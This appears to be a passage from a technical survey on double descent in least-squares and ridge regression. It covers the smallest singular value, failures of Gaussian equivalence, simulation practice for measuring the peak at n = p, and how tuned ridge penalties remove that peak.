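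As λ goes to zero, this formula again goes to infinity. For a fixed dataset, however, the error stops changing much once the penalty nλ falls below the smallest squared singular value, which is typically of order 1/n. This happens when λ is about 1/n². At that λ, the formula gives σ²n/2, which is the same order as the typical error of the unpenalised fit.

For random features, the order of the limits matters even away from the threshold. Mei and Montanari conjecture, but do not prove, that letting λ go to zero after the dimensions go to infinity gives the error of the minimum-norm fit.

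### The smallest singular value of a square matrix

For independent entries, a different kind of universality holds at n = p. It concerns the distribution of the smallest singular value s, which stays random in the limit. Edelman found this distribution for Gaussian entries in 1988:

P(n·s² ≤ t) → 1 − exp(−t/2 − √t)

Tao and Vu proved in *Random matrices: The distribution of the smallest singular values* (2009) that non-Gaussian entries give the same limit as Gaussian ones, provided the entries are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, variance one and enough finite moments.

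The median of n·s² in this limit is about 0.30, so the largest term in Σ 1/sₖ² has a median of about 3.4n. That term exceeds about 100n in one matrix in ten and about 10,000n in one in a hundred. These figures are the same for random signs, uniform entries and Gaussian entries when n is large.

Tao and Vu prove the same for the joint distribution of the k smallest singular values, where k can grow as a small power of n, and obtain similar results for rectangular matrices. These few singular values contribute most of the sum, so the whole noise-induced error, divided by n, should also have the same limiting distribution for all such entries.

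*Optimal Smoothed Analysis and Quantitative Universality for the Smallest Singular Value* (2022) gives the first bounds on how far the distribution of the smallest singular value at finite n can be from its limit. These bounds control the probability of common events, but the probability of very rare events can still differ by a large factor, and at the threshold those rare events determine the mean test error.

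### Random signs have a finite mean

When n = p, linear regression on features that are ±1 with equal probability has a typical test error of order σ²n, the same as with Gaussian features, by Tao and Vu's theorem. However, its mean error is finite for every n, while the mean error with Gaussian features is infinite.

The average noise-induced error is finite because there are only 2^(n²) different n × n matrices with entries ±1, and each gives a finite error. This holds even for singular matrices, because the pseudoinverse does not invert singular values that are exactly zero.

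With n = p = 2, there are 16 such matrices. In half of them, the two rows are perpendicular, both squared singular values are 2, and the noise-induced error is σ². In the other half, the two rows are equal or negatives of each other, the only nonzero squared singular value is 4, and the error is σ²/4. The mean error over all 16 matrices is 0.625σ².

Larger sign matrices can have much smaller singular values, but only down to a limit. The determinant of a 10 × 10 sign matrix is a multiple of 2⁹ = 512, and its absolute value is the product of the ten singular values. If the determinant is not zero, this product is at least 512. The squares of the singular values add up to 100, so any nine singular values have a product of at most about 51,000. The tenth is therefore at least 0.01, and no term 1/sₖ² can exceed 10,000. Applying the same reasoning to smaller blocks gives the same bound for the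 nonzero singular values of singular matrices. By Edelman's formula, about 3% of 10 × 10 Gaussian matrices have a term above 10,000, and their terms have no upper limit.

For random signs at the threshold, the mean error is finite at every n, but the mean error divided by n grows without bound as n increases. This is because 1/(n·s²) converges in distribution to a limit with an infinite mean, and when non-negative random quantities converge to such a limit, their means cannot stay bounded.

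## When the Gaussian replacement gives wrong answers

Gaussian equivalence can fail in two ways, and only one of them affects least squares. Both failures follow from the previous section's formula for how much one new sample raises the ridge objective, (y₀ − xᵀb)²/(1 + xᵀH⁻¹x). The average of the numerator depends only on the means and covariances of the features and label, even if the prediction xᵀb is far from Gaussian. A non-Gaussian prediction therefore matters only if the training loss or the test loss is not squared error. The second failure occurs when the denominator varies between samples, and the Gaussian replacement can then give the wrong test error even for squared loss.

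### A target that depends on one input direction

*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies random features when n and p both grow as the square of the input dimension d. When the target depends on only a few input directions, Gaussian equivalence fails if either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

Their simplest example is regression on degree-2 polynomials. The input z has d independent standard Gaussian entries, and the features are (zᵢ² − 1)/√2 for each i and zᵢzⱼ for each pair i < j, which makes d(d + 1)/2 features. Any linear function of them has the form

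(zᵀBz − tr B)/√2

for some symmetric d × d matrix B. The labels are such a function, without noise, and B⋆ is its matrix. The ridge fit's matrix is then a multiple of B⋆ plus a remainder whose eigenvalues all tend to zero.

If B⋆ comes from random coefficients, its eigenvalues also tend to zero, so the prediction is a sum of many small independent terms and is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. If the target instead depends on a single direction u, then B⋆ = uuᵀ, which has one eigenvalue equal to 1. The prediction then contains a multiple of ((uᵀz)² − 1)/√2, a shifted chi-squared variable that stays non-Gaussian however large d is.

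Both targets have mean zero and variance one, and the Gaussian model is the same for both. Always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 1 for each target, but the mean absolute error of that prediction is 0.80 for the random target and 0.68 for the single-direction one. The random target is positive half the time, while the single-direction target is positive only 32% of the time, which matters when classifying by sign.

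Wen and colleagues tested this with random ReLU features, d = 50, n/d² = 0.5 (1,250 samples) and λ = 10⁻³. One target was a cubic polynomial of a single direction. The other combined all polynomials of the same degrees with random coefficients. They trained with squared loss or hinge loss (a classification loss) and measured squared test error or the share of misclassified inputs. The Gaussian predictions matched the simulations in all four combinations for the random target, but only with squared loss and squared test error for the single-direction target.

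Linear regression judged by squared error is therefore the exception to this failure, but the theory supports this only for ridge regression. Wen and colleagues' theorems require a penalty λ that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/log d. They say the proof extends to λ = d^(−c) for a small enough c > 0, but that exact interpolation would need a different proof strategy.

### The corrected model

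The repair is to leave the one troublesome component alone and replace everything else. Let θ⋆ be the unit vector of target coefficients in the polynomial example. The corrected feature vector is

((uᵀz)² − 1)/√2 · θ⋆ + (I − θ⋆θ⋆ᵀ)g

where g is a standard Gaussian vector independent of z. The first term is the non-Gaussian component that determines the label, and the second fills all the perpendicular directions with Gaussian noise. The covariance is the same as before. A target that depends on s directions needs s(s + 1)/2 such components, one for each degree-2 polynomial in those directions.

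Wen and colleagues prove that this model gives the right training and test errors for random features, under technical conditions that include a polynomial activation. Like Hu and Lu's proof, theirs swaps samples one at a time, but it does so in two rounds. The first round replaces the feature components of degree three and above, and the second replaces the remaining linear and quadratic components, except those that depend only on the target's directions.

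In classification, the Gaussian model also predicts the wrong interpolation threshold. A classifier interpolates once some linear function of the features has the correct sign on every training sample. The number of features this takes depends on the labels, unlike in least squares. With d = 50 and n/d² = 0.45, interpolating purely random labels took about half as many features as samples. When the labels carried signal, the threshold moved, and only the corrected model predicted the new threshold.

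### Clusters with different covariances

The second kind of failure comes from the denominator. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) use a non-rigorous method from statistical physics to analyse regression on mixtures of Gaussian clusters. When n > p and the penalty tends to zero, they find that the training error tends to σ²(1 − p/n) whatever the clusters' covariances, but that the test error depends on those covariances.

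The training result follows from the same algebra as for random labels, so agreement between theory and data on this quantity is again no evidence that the features behave like Gaussian features.

In their counterexample for the test error, 80% of the samples come from a cluster in which half of the features have variance 0.1 and the other half have variance 1.9. The remaining 20% come from a cluster with the variances swapped. Solving their equations at n = 2p gives a noise-induced error of about 1.37σ², compared with σ² for Gaussian features with any invertible covariance.

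The difference comes from leverage, which affects the error through the average of h/(1 − h) in the proof of the lower bound. Leverage averages 0.5 here, but it is about 0.43 for samples from the common cluster and about 0.79 for samples from the rare one. The rare cluster has only 0.4p samples, and they supply most of the variation along half of the p directions, so the fit relies heavily on each of them. Because h/(1 − h) is convex, uneven leverage raises the error. This is why Mourtada describes Gaussian features as almost the easiest.

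The same equations still give a divergence at n = p. As n falls towards p, the average leverage tends to 1. No leverage can exceed 1, so the leverage in every cluster must also tend to 1, and h/(1 − h) grows without bound.

Pesce and colleagues also used real images, with labels from a random linear function plus noise. On greyscale CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they fitted the raw pixels, wavelet features and orthogonal random projections. In each case the training error followed the formula, but the test error clearly deviated from it. After a random nonlinear feature map, the test errors on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets matched the Gaussian curve, including its peak. Pesce and colleagues suggest that the random map makes the clusters' covariances more alike, but they did not measure this separately.

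### Targets aligned with the clusters

Pesce and colleagues report another failure when the target correlates with the cluster centres. Take two clusters centred at m and −m, each with identity covariance, and compare them with a single Gaussian that has identity covariance. For n > p and no penalty, the errors agree for every β. For n < p, with ν = n/p, the mixture adds

−(βᵀm)² (1 − ν)(ν²‖m‖² + 2ν − 1)/(1 + ν‖m‖²)²

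to the excess risk. If ‖β‖ = 1, ‖m‖ = 2 and the two vectors point the same way, the bias at n = p/2 is 0.28 instead of 0.50. The correction vanishes as n approaches p, and the noise-induced error doesn't change at all.

This failure is weaker than it looks, because the single Gaussian in the comparison ignores the spread between the two centres. The features' full second-moment matrix is I + mmᵀ, and substituting it into the limiting bias formula for correlated Gaussian features gives exactly the same correction. So a Gaussian with the right overall covariance predicts the squared error correctly here. This fits the rule about the denominator, since xᵀH⁻¹x is nearly the same for samples from both clusters.

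### Samples of very different lengths

Suppose each feature vector is x = r·z, where z is an ordinary random vector, such as a Gaussian one, and r is a positive number that varies between samples and is independent of z. Statisticians call such features elliptical when z is Gaussian. If r² averages 1, x and z have the same covariance, so under Gaussian equivalence both would give the same error.

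El Karoui and Kösters (2011), in *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results*, stress that standard random matrix models implicitly impose a geometry in which whitened samples all have nearly the same length, and that varying r breaks this geometry. They recommend checking a dataset with histograms of lengths and inner products. Earlier, *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices* (2009) had shown that the equation behind the Marchenko–Pastur law does not hold for elliptical data, and had derived the limiting spectrum for such data.

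For n > p, letting the penalty go to zero in El Karoui and Kösters's approximation gives a noise-induced error of σ²q, where q solves

average of 1/(1 + r²q) = 1 − p/n

A sample with length factor r has leverage r²q/(1 + r²q), so this equation again sets the average leverage to p/n. If r is always 1, q is the Gaussian value p/(n − p). Otherwise q is larger, by the same convexity argument, and it still diverges as n approaches p.

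For p > n, the distances dⱼ give an exact answer when z has independent standard Gaussian entries. Rescaling the samples doesn't change the span of the others, but it multiplies dⱼ by rⱼ. The average noise-induced error is therefore

σ² · E[1/r²] · n/(p − n − 1)

for p ≥ n + 2, which is the Gaussian value times the mean of 1/r². That mean is at least 1. The bias stays the same, because the row space does.

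As a heavy-tailed example, suppose the features follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. They have finite variance but no finite third moment, and the mean of 1/r² is 3. The table gives the noise-induced error in units of σ², for large n and p.

| n/p | Gaussian | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 27 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

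Near the threshold, short samples (those whose feature vectors have small norm) cause most of the increase in test error. Once there are more features than samples, the fit must reproduce every label exactly, and fitting a given label error on a short sample takes large coefficients. With many more samples than features, short samples have little leverage, so they have little effect on the fit.

Very short samples can make the peak appear to be away from n = p. In the earlier example with length factors of 1.41 and 0.01, the noise-induced error climbs from about σ² at n = 3p to 70σ² at n = 2p and 5,000σ² at n = 1.5p. The error still diverges at n = p, but it rises steeply near n = 2p, where the number of long samples equals the number of features. If the short samples had length zero, X would lose rank and the peak would actually move to n = 2p.

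### Infinite variance and stock returns

*High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to features with infinite variance, again using a non-rigorous method that agreed well with simulations. The density of r falls as r^(−2a−1), so the variance is finite only for a > 1. When the noise variance is finite, the squared error of the ridge coefficients shrinks in proportion to p/n for a > 1, and faster, as (p/n)^(1/a), for a < 1. The rate is faster for a < 1 because a few enormous samples carry a signal much larger than their label noise.

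Even with better coefficients, the mean squared test error is infinite at every n, because it multiplies the coefficient error by the features' infinite variance. The test error therefore has no peak, but the coefficient error still diverges at n = p, because the equation for q does not require finite variance and its solution diverges there as before.

In the same paper, Adomaityte and colleagues ran a test on the daily returns of 858 stocks over 2,519 days. They generated labels from a linear model with Gaussian noise and fitted them by ridge regression. A Gaussian model with identity covariance predicted the coefficient error poorly, and adding the measured power-law spread of lengths brought the prediction much closer. The test shows that lengths matter. But neither model included the strong correlations between stock returns, so the test doesn't show how well a Gaussian model with the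 full covariance would have done.

For losses other than squared error, *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (2013) says that its rigorous results extend easily to samples of varying length, but it does not write out the extension.

### Which claims survive

Even when the Gaussian replacement fails, the test error still peaks at n = p, provided X has full rank and the training loss is squared error. If the features also have finite second moments, Holzmüller's theorem guarantees an average error of at least σ²n there. The height and shape of the curve, however, can differ from the Gaussian prediction.

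| Failure | Peak and its location | Height and shape |
|---|---|---|
| Target depends on a few directions, squared loss | At n = p | Gaussian prediction holds for ridge regression |
| Same target, classification loss | Peak remains, but the threshold depends on the labels | Gaussian prediction fails |
| Clusters with different covariances | At n = p | Error can be higher than the Gaussian value |
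| Target aligned with cluster centres | At n = p | Bias changes for n < p unless the Gaussian model includes the spread between centres |
| Varying lengths, finite variance | At n = p, though the steep rise may start earlier | Noise-induced error is higher on both sides |
| Varying lengths, infinite variance | At n = p for the coefficient error only | Mean squared test error is infinite at every n |
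| Some samples of length zero | Where the number of nonzero samples equals p | Gaussian curve for the full sample size fails |

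## Simulations that isolate the causes of the peak

The theorems so far give averages, limits and bounds. A simulation can also show how far the test error from a single training set strays from the average, and it lets an experimenter remove one supposed cause of the peak while holding everything else fixed.

### Gaussian features with a known answer

Nakkiran simulated the simplest case, with 1,000 independent standard Gaussian features, a true coefficient vector of length 1 and label noise with standard deviation 0.1, so σ² = 0.01. As the number of samples n grows, the mean test error over 50 trials falls, rises to a peak at n = 1,000 and falls again. Nakkiran reports that this curve agrees closely with the limiting formulas.

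The exact finite-size formulas for Gaussian features give the following average heights. The test error is 0.01 higher than the excess risk throughout.

| n | Error from missed directions | Noise-induced error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.510 |
| 900 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.191 |
| 950 | 0.050 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| 990 | 0.010 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 998 | 0.002 | 9.98 | 9.98 |
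| 999 to 1,001 | at most 0.001 | infinite | infinite |
| 1,002 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Before the peak, the excess risk is lowest at about n = 900. Someone who has 900 samples and collects more needs about 1,054 in total before the average excess risk drops below its value at 900. Between 990 and 1,010 samples, the fit does worse on average than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 1.

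Nakkiran's plot of the theory splits the error differently from this table because it averages the fit over training features as well as label noise. The bias is then (1 − n/p)²‖β‖², and the rest of the error from missed directions counts as variance. At n = 500, the 0.500 splits into 0.25 of bias and 0.25 of variance.

The same theory predicts the scatter of the dots. At n = 900, the standard deviation of a single trial's excess risk is about 0.02, a tenth of the mean. At n = 990, it is about 0.59, half the mean, so an average of 50 trials has a standard error of about 0.08. The limiting formula gives 1.00 at n = 990 and the exact formula gives 1.11, a difference that is barely detectable with 50 trials.

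### Removing one ingredient at a time

A large error requires a small singular value, residuals along the matching uₖ and test inputs that vary along the matching vₖ. Gaussian simulations cannot show whether real data have all three, so in 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues ran ordinary least squares on three public datasets: California Housing, Diabetes and the World Health Organization's Life Expectancy data. They also used a synthetic dataset in which one model generates the labels and another learns them. They kept the features fixed and varied n.

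On all four datasets, the test error spiked at n = p, and the smallest nonzero singular value was lowest near the same point. The thresholds occur at small n because these datasets have few features. The standard versions of California Housing and Diabetes have 8 and 10, respectively.

Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated the sweep with one change at a time:

- To remove small singular values, they set every singular value of X below a cutoff to zero, and tried several cutoffs.
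- To remove test variation along the weak directions, they projected the test inputs onto the leading singular directions of the training features.
- To remove the residuals, they fitted a linear model to the whole dataset and replaced every training and test label with that model's prediction.

The third change eliminated the peak. According to the captions in *Double Descent Demystified*, the first two either "diminished" or eliminated it. The paper's first version, from March 2023, stated simply that each change prevents the peak. A workshop version from the same year states that each "partially or wholly prevents the divergence".

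These outcomes follow from the algebra for a fixed training set, including the fact that a low cutoff only shrinks the peak while a high one removes it. The projection works only because it drops the weak directions. Projecting test inputs onto all the singular directions of X would leave the noise-induced error unchanged, since X⁺ε already lies in their span.

The unmodified curves are therefore the more informative part of the experiment. On these datasets, the residuals evidently have a sizeable component along the weakest uₖ, which the algebra does not guarantee for data such as a table of house prices. But Schaeffer and colleagues chose the datasets because they were easy to obtain, and a peak at 8 or 10 samples is weak evidence about how high the peak would be with thousands of features.

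With fewer samples than features, the test error was low for California Housing, Diabetes and the synthetic data but stayed high for Life Expectancy. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to bias, which removing small singular values does not reduce.

### Features trained to minimise the error

Holzmüller's theorem gives a lower bound on the average noise-induced error, but it does not show how close a good choice of features can come to that bound. To test this, Holzmüller trained feature maps, the functions that turn an input into features, to minimise that error. The maps had p = 30 outputs and were trained for either n = 15 or n = 60.

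At n = 15, the lower bound on the error is 0.94σ² and the average for independent Gaussian features is 1.07σ², so even perfect training could cut the Gaussian error by only about an eighth. Feature vectors of fixed length and uniformly random direction achieve 1.00σ² without training. At n = 60 there is even less room for improvement, since the bound is 0.97σ² and the Gaussian average is 1.03σ².

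The trained features did not beat the bound. If features that meet the theorem's assumptions had clearly beaten it, there would have been a mistake in the proof or the code. Training the features for sizes far from the threshold couldn't have removed the peak either, because any features that meet the assumptions have an average error of at least 30σ² at n = p = 30.

### Moving the peak with redundant features

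The location of the peak depends on the number of fitted features, not the number of raw inputs. Schaeffer and colleagues show this by fitting up to 200 Legendre polynomials to 2t + cos(25t), a function of a single number t. The peak comes where the number of polynomials equals the number of samples.

In *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022) found that the peak's location in a linear regression depended on the rank of the feature matrix rather than the number of coefficients. By varying the matrix's redundancy, they could move the peak to an arbitrary coefficient count. Holzmüller's theorem predicts this behaviour for exactly redundant features.

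Singh and colleagues measure rank through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In linear regression, its nonzero eigenvalues are proportional to sₖ², so a near-zero eigenvalue corresponds to a near-zero singular value. The Hessian is also defined for neural networks, which have no fixed feature matrix.

A 2022 experiment used small networks of two and three layers, trained with squared loss on MNIST1D, a compact digit dataset with 40 inputs and 10 classes. The test loss peaked where the number of parameters was about 10n, one for each label entry, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue fell towards zero at the same point. This is a correlation across network widths, since the experiment had no intervention like the ones on the tabular data. The networks also had to be small, because the computation needed to find every eigenvalue grows as the cube of the number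 of parameters.

With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the peak moved to about n parameters, and the whole Hessian nearly vanished there. So the parameter count at the peak depends on the loss as well as the data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions more generally that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models.

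### Two peaks in one model

*Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* separates the effects of input dimension and feature count by letting them differ. In its random-feature simulations, each input has d = 100 independent Gaussian entries, and a fixed random layer turns it into p = 1,000 features. The target is linear in the input, and the label noise has five times the variance of the signal. A small ridge penalty keeps the fit stable. With tanh features, as the number of training examples n grows, the test error peaks near n = d = 100 and again near n = p = 1,000.

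Gaussian equivalence explains why by splitting each feature into a linear part and independent noise. The linear parts of all 1,000 features span only 100 dimensions, so they reach full rank at n = 100, while the noise parts reach full rank at n = 1,000. The earlier example with 50 strong and 50 weak features had a similar structure.

The relative height of the two peaks depends on how linear the activation function is. The linear part of the activation accounts for none of a feature's mean square with the absolute value, half with ReLU, about 92% with tanh, and all of it with a linear activation. As this share rises, the peak at n = d grows and the one at n = p shrinks. With a linear activation, only the peak at n = d remains, because the 1,000 features then have rank 100.

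Three further comparisons show that the peaks have different causes:

- Without label noise, the peak at n = d vanishes and the one at n = p remains, because the fit still depends on which random features the experimenter happened to draw.
- Averaging the predictions of ten models with independently drawn features shrinks the peak at n = p and hardly affects the one at n = d.
- The norm of the fitted coefficients peaks only at n = p. At n = d the norm of the fit's linear part, written as a function of the raw input, peaks instead.

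The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance does not have a local minimum at n = d. Someone who monitored only the smallest singular value or the coefficient norm would miss this peak.

The same 2020 paper reports experiments on three-layer networks trained on labels from another, untrained network, with 196 inputs per sample. Under heavy label noise, both peaks appeared, the one at n = d early in training and the other late. On CIFAR-10 photographs, however, a broad region of high error below n = d replaced the first peak late in training, and the position of the second peak grew more slowly than the parameter count. For random-feature models on reduced MNIST images, where only the last layer is trained, the peaks stayed at n = d and n = p.

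### Measuring and plotting the peak

An average over trials is a poor measure of the peak's height, because the mean error at the threshold can be infinite. In Nakkiran's set-up with n = p = 1,000, Edelman's limiting formula implies that the largest term of the noise-induced error, σ²/sₖ² for the smallest singular value, has a median of about 34. In a batch of 50 trials, the largest such term has a median of about 53,000, which alone adds more than 1,000 to the batch's mean. That contribution lies between about 270 and 6,100 in half of all batches. Two people running the same code with different random seeds could easily report peaks that differ tenfold.

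The median is steadier, though 50 trials still leave it imprecise. For the largest term, a 95% interval for the median runs from about 18 to 74 with 50 trials, and from about 29 to 39 with 1,000. The 10% and 90% quantiles are about 5 and 990, so a plot that shows them needs a logarithmic axis. However, the median does not estimate the mean. Holzmüller's theorem bounds the mean, so a median below that bound would not contradict it.

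Holzmüller plotted means estimated from 10,000 to 100,000 random draws, with standard-error bands, and left out n = 28 to 32 for p = 30. For Gaussian features, the mean is infinite at n = 29, 30 and 31, while at n = 28 and 32 the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The variance is also infinite at n = 27 and 33, so a standard error is unreliable there too. Some of the ReLU results were so heavy-tailed that outliers dominated them even with this many draws.

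Results from a small number of runs deserve particular caution. Singh and colleagues show the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, which would rarely include the kind of extreme run that dominates a mean. With real data, the mean over training subsets is finite because a table has only finitely many subsets, but a few bad subsets can still dominate it. In the notes to their code, Schaeffer and colleagues warn that fewer repeats give "fast but noisy results".

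With whitened features, a program can avoid part of the scatter between trials by computing the noise-induced error from the singular values alone, without drawing labels. In Nakkiran's set-up at n = 990, label noise accounts for about 90% of the variance between trials, so this calculation gives the same precision with a tenth as many feature matrices. The mean is still infinite at the threshold, because the remaining variation comes from the singular values.

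Numerical settings also affect the peak's height. Holzmüller's simulations used a ridge penalty of 10⁻¹², and many pseudoinverse routines set the smallest singular values to zero. Either can lower the most extreme errors, so a reported peak height means little without the penalty or cutoff used to compute it.

A simulation can miss the peak if the sample sizes are too widely spaced. In Nakkiran's set-up, n = 850, 950, 1,050 and 1,150 would give average excess risks of about 0.21, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.07, which looks like a slight bump. Adding n = 990 and n = 1,010 would reveal errors above 1. The spacing needs to be finest around the point where n equals the rank of the features. If the features are nonlinear functions of a lower-dimensional input, it also needs to be fine around the input dimension.

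## How ridge penalties, early stopping and numerical cutoffs remove the peak

Test error diverges at n = p because least squares multiplies the label component along each singular direction by 1/s, where s is the corresponding singular value. Ridge regression, early stopping and the cutoffs in numerical software all replace 1/s with a factor that stays bounded as s approaches zero. All three methods add bias, but in different amounts.

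### A bounded factor

With the training loss divided by n, as before, a ridge penalty λ turns 1/s into

s/(s² + nλ)

This factor peaks at s = √(nλ), where it equals 1/(2√(nλ)), and approaches zero as s approaches zero. With 1,000 samples and 1,000 independent features of unit variance (n = p = 1,000), the smallest singular value has a median of about 0.017. At that value, least squares multiplies the label noise along the corresponding direction by 58, while ridge with λ = 0.01 multiplies it by 0.0017.

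The cap on this factor gives the earlier bound of σ²p/(4nλ) on the noise-induced error for whitened features. For other features, the bound is multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of Σ. So for every λ > 0, the average noise-induced error at n = p is finite, and the rare enormous errors disappear.

However, ridge recovers only a fraction s²/(s² + nλ) of the signal along each direction, so the fit is biased even when the data span every direction.

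### The error at n = p

Write u = s²/n for the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n. For whitened features, the excess risk averaged over the label noise and over the direction of β is

‖β‖² · avg[λ²/(u + λ)²] + σ²γ · avg[u/(u + λ)²]

where the averages run over all p eigenvalues, including zeros. Both averages follow from the average of 1/(u + λ) and its derivative with respect to λ. For independent features in the proportional limit with γ = 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives (q − 1)/2 for the average of 1/(u + λ), with q = √(1 + 4/λ). Substituting gives

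excess risk = ‖β‖²/q + σ²(q − 1)²/(4q)

which is the γ = 1 case of a formula that Hastie and colleagues derive for every γ. For small λ, q is close to 2/√λ, and the excess risk is roughly

σ²/(2√λ) + ‖β‖²√λ/2

The square roots arise because eigenvalues crowd towards zero at the threshold, where a fraction of about 0.64√λ lies below a small λ. Ridge suppresses most of the signal along those directions, so the bias is of order ‖β‖²√λ. Each direction with an eigenvalue near λ adds about σ²/(4nλ) of noise, and there are on the order of n√λ such directions, so the total noise is of order σ²/√λ.

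With ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the exact formula gives an excess risk of 0.50 for λ = 0.0001, 0.095 for λ = 0.01 and 0.45 for λ = 1. A penalty ten times larger or smaller than the best value, λ = 0.01, raises the excess risk to about 0.17, so even a rough choice of λ removes most of the peak.

### The best penalty

Suppose each direction carries the same share of the signal on average, ‖β‖²/p. For independent Gaussian features this is true of any fixed β, because the directions vₖ are uniformly random. With τ = nλ, a direction with singular value s then contributes

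(τ²‖β‖²/p + σ²s²)/(s² + τ)²

to the excess risk. The derivative with respect to τ has the same sign as τ‖β‖²/p − σ², whatever s is. Every contribution with s > 0 is therefore smallest at the same point, τ = pσ²/‖β‖², or

λ = γσ²/‖β‖²

At that penalty each direction contributes σ²/(s² + τ). In the proportional limit, the total at γ = 1 is

σ²(−1 + √(1 + 4‖β‖²/σ²))/2

which is about 0.095 for norm 1 and σ = 0.1. When the signal is strong, this is close to σ‖β‖, so halving the standard deviation of the noise only halves the error at the threshold. With many more samples than features, it would cut the error to a quarter.

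*Spectral Regularization Beyond Ridge Regression* (2026) considers all rules that multiply the least-squares coefficient along each direction by a number between 0 and 1. When the signal is equal in every direction, ridge with this penalty does better than every other such rule in each direction.

The table uses Nakkiran's set-up again, with p = 1,000, norm 1 and σ = 0.1. The first column of errors shows the exact averages without a penalty, and the other two show large-n limits.

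| n | No penalty | λ = 0.0001 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 900 | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.155 |
| 990 | 1.11 | 0.454 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| 1,010 | 1.11 | 0.444 | 0.090 |
| 1,100 | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A penalty that is too small makes the peak finite without removing it. Far from the threshold, tuning hardly matters in this example.

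### More samples with a tuned penalty

The last column falls at every step, and Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues prove in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that it cannot rise. If the features are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the linear model is correct and the noise is Gaussian, the expected test error of optimally tuned ridge never rises when n increases by one. This holds for every β and all finite n and p.

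The proof is short. The tuned excess risk is the average of

Σₖ σ²/(sₖ² + pσ²/‖β‖²)

over training sets, where the sum covers all p directions and sₖ = 0 for those the data miss. Adding a row to X never lowers any of the ordered singular values, so no term can grow. Without a penalty, a direction that the data have only just reached goes from contributing no noise to contributing σ²/s², which may be huge. With the tuned penalty, a missed direction already contributes its full signal ‖β‖²/p, and a weak measurement of it can only reduce that.

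Nakkiran and colleagues sum the training loss over samples instead of averaging it, so their best penalty is pσ²/‖β‖² at every sample size n. They show that, with the loss summed this way, any larger constant penalty also keeps test error from rising with n.

Their guarantee can fail without its assumptions, as their counterexample shows. Each sample has a single nonzero feature. With probability 98% it is the first feature and the label is 1, and with probability 2% it is the second and the label is 20 or −20 at random. The best predictor is linear, but only the second feature has noisy labels. It needs a lot of shrinkage and the first needs little, yet the same penalty applies to both. Even with the best penalty for each sample size, the expected test error rises from below 8.157 with one sample to above 8.179 with two.

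For Gaussian features with unequal variances or correlations, Nakkiran and colleagues prove the result only for a modified penalty, bᵀΣb, which amounts to ordinary ridge on whitened features. They conjecture that the standard penalty also works. In one of their simulations, 15 features have variance 10 and the other 15 have variance 1. The unpenalised error peaks at both n = 15 and n = 30, and tuned ridge removes both peaks, though the best penalty now changes with n.

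Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, prove that in the proportional limit, for features of the form Σ^(1/2)z and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the error of optimally tuned ridge regression never falls as p/n rises. The labels need not follow a linear model. The proof uses the average of minimum-norm fits on random subsets of k samples. For fixed p/k, the error of this average never rises as n grows, and with the best k it equals the error of the best ridge fit. The conjecture for finite n is stronger and does not follow from this result.

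Tuning the penalty can also make the threshold, p = n, close to the best number of features, although it is the worst for the unpenalised fit. Hastie and colleagues study a case where the features outside the model carry a share (1 + γ)⁻² of the signal. With σ² = 1 and a total signal-to-noise ratio of 5, their formulas give a tuned excess risk of 3.46 at p = n/2, 3.24 at p = n and 3.54 at p = 2n.

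### Choosing λ from the data

The formula for the best penalty contains σ² and ‖β‖², which are usually unknown. The standard alternative is leave-one-out cross-validation: drop one sample, fit the rest, record the squared error on the dropped sample, and average over all samples. Ridge does not require n separate fits, because the leave-one-out error equals

CV(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ)]²

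where ŷᵢ is the fitted value from the full data and hᵢ is the leverage of sample i in the ridge fit, the i-th diagonal entry of X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each leverage with the average one:

GCV(λ) = (1/n)‖y − ŷ‖² / (1 − d/n)², with d = Σₖ sₖ²/(sₖ² + nλ)

The number d measures how many coefficients the fit effectively uses. It equals the rank of X at λ = 0 and shrinks as λ grows.

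Hastie and colleagues prove that, when the features are independent with equal variance and β has no preferred direction, the λ that minimises either criterion gives the same limiting risk as the best λ. The result requires restricting the search for λ to a fixed interval that contains the best λ and excludes zero, because they prove convergence only on such intervals.

Near n = p, that exclusion has practical consequences. For p ≥ n, both the training residuals and 1 − d/n go to zero with λ, so a direct calculation divides one rounding error by another. Hastie and colleagues avoid this in the leave-one-out formula by rewriting it in terms of (XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹, which leaves a finite limit. GCV has a finite limit too:

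GCV(0) = n · Σₖ (uₖᵀy)²/sₖ⁴ / (Σₖ 1/sₖ²)²

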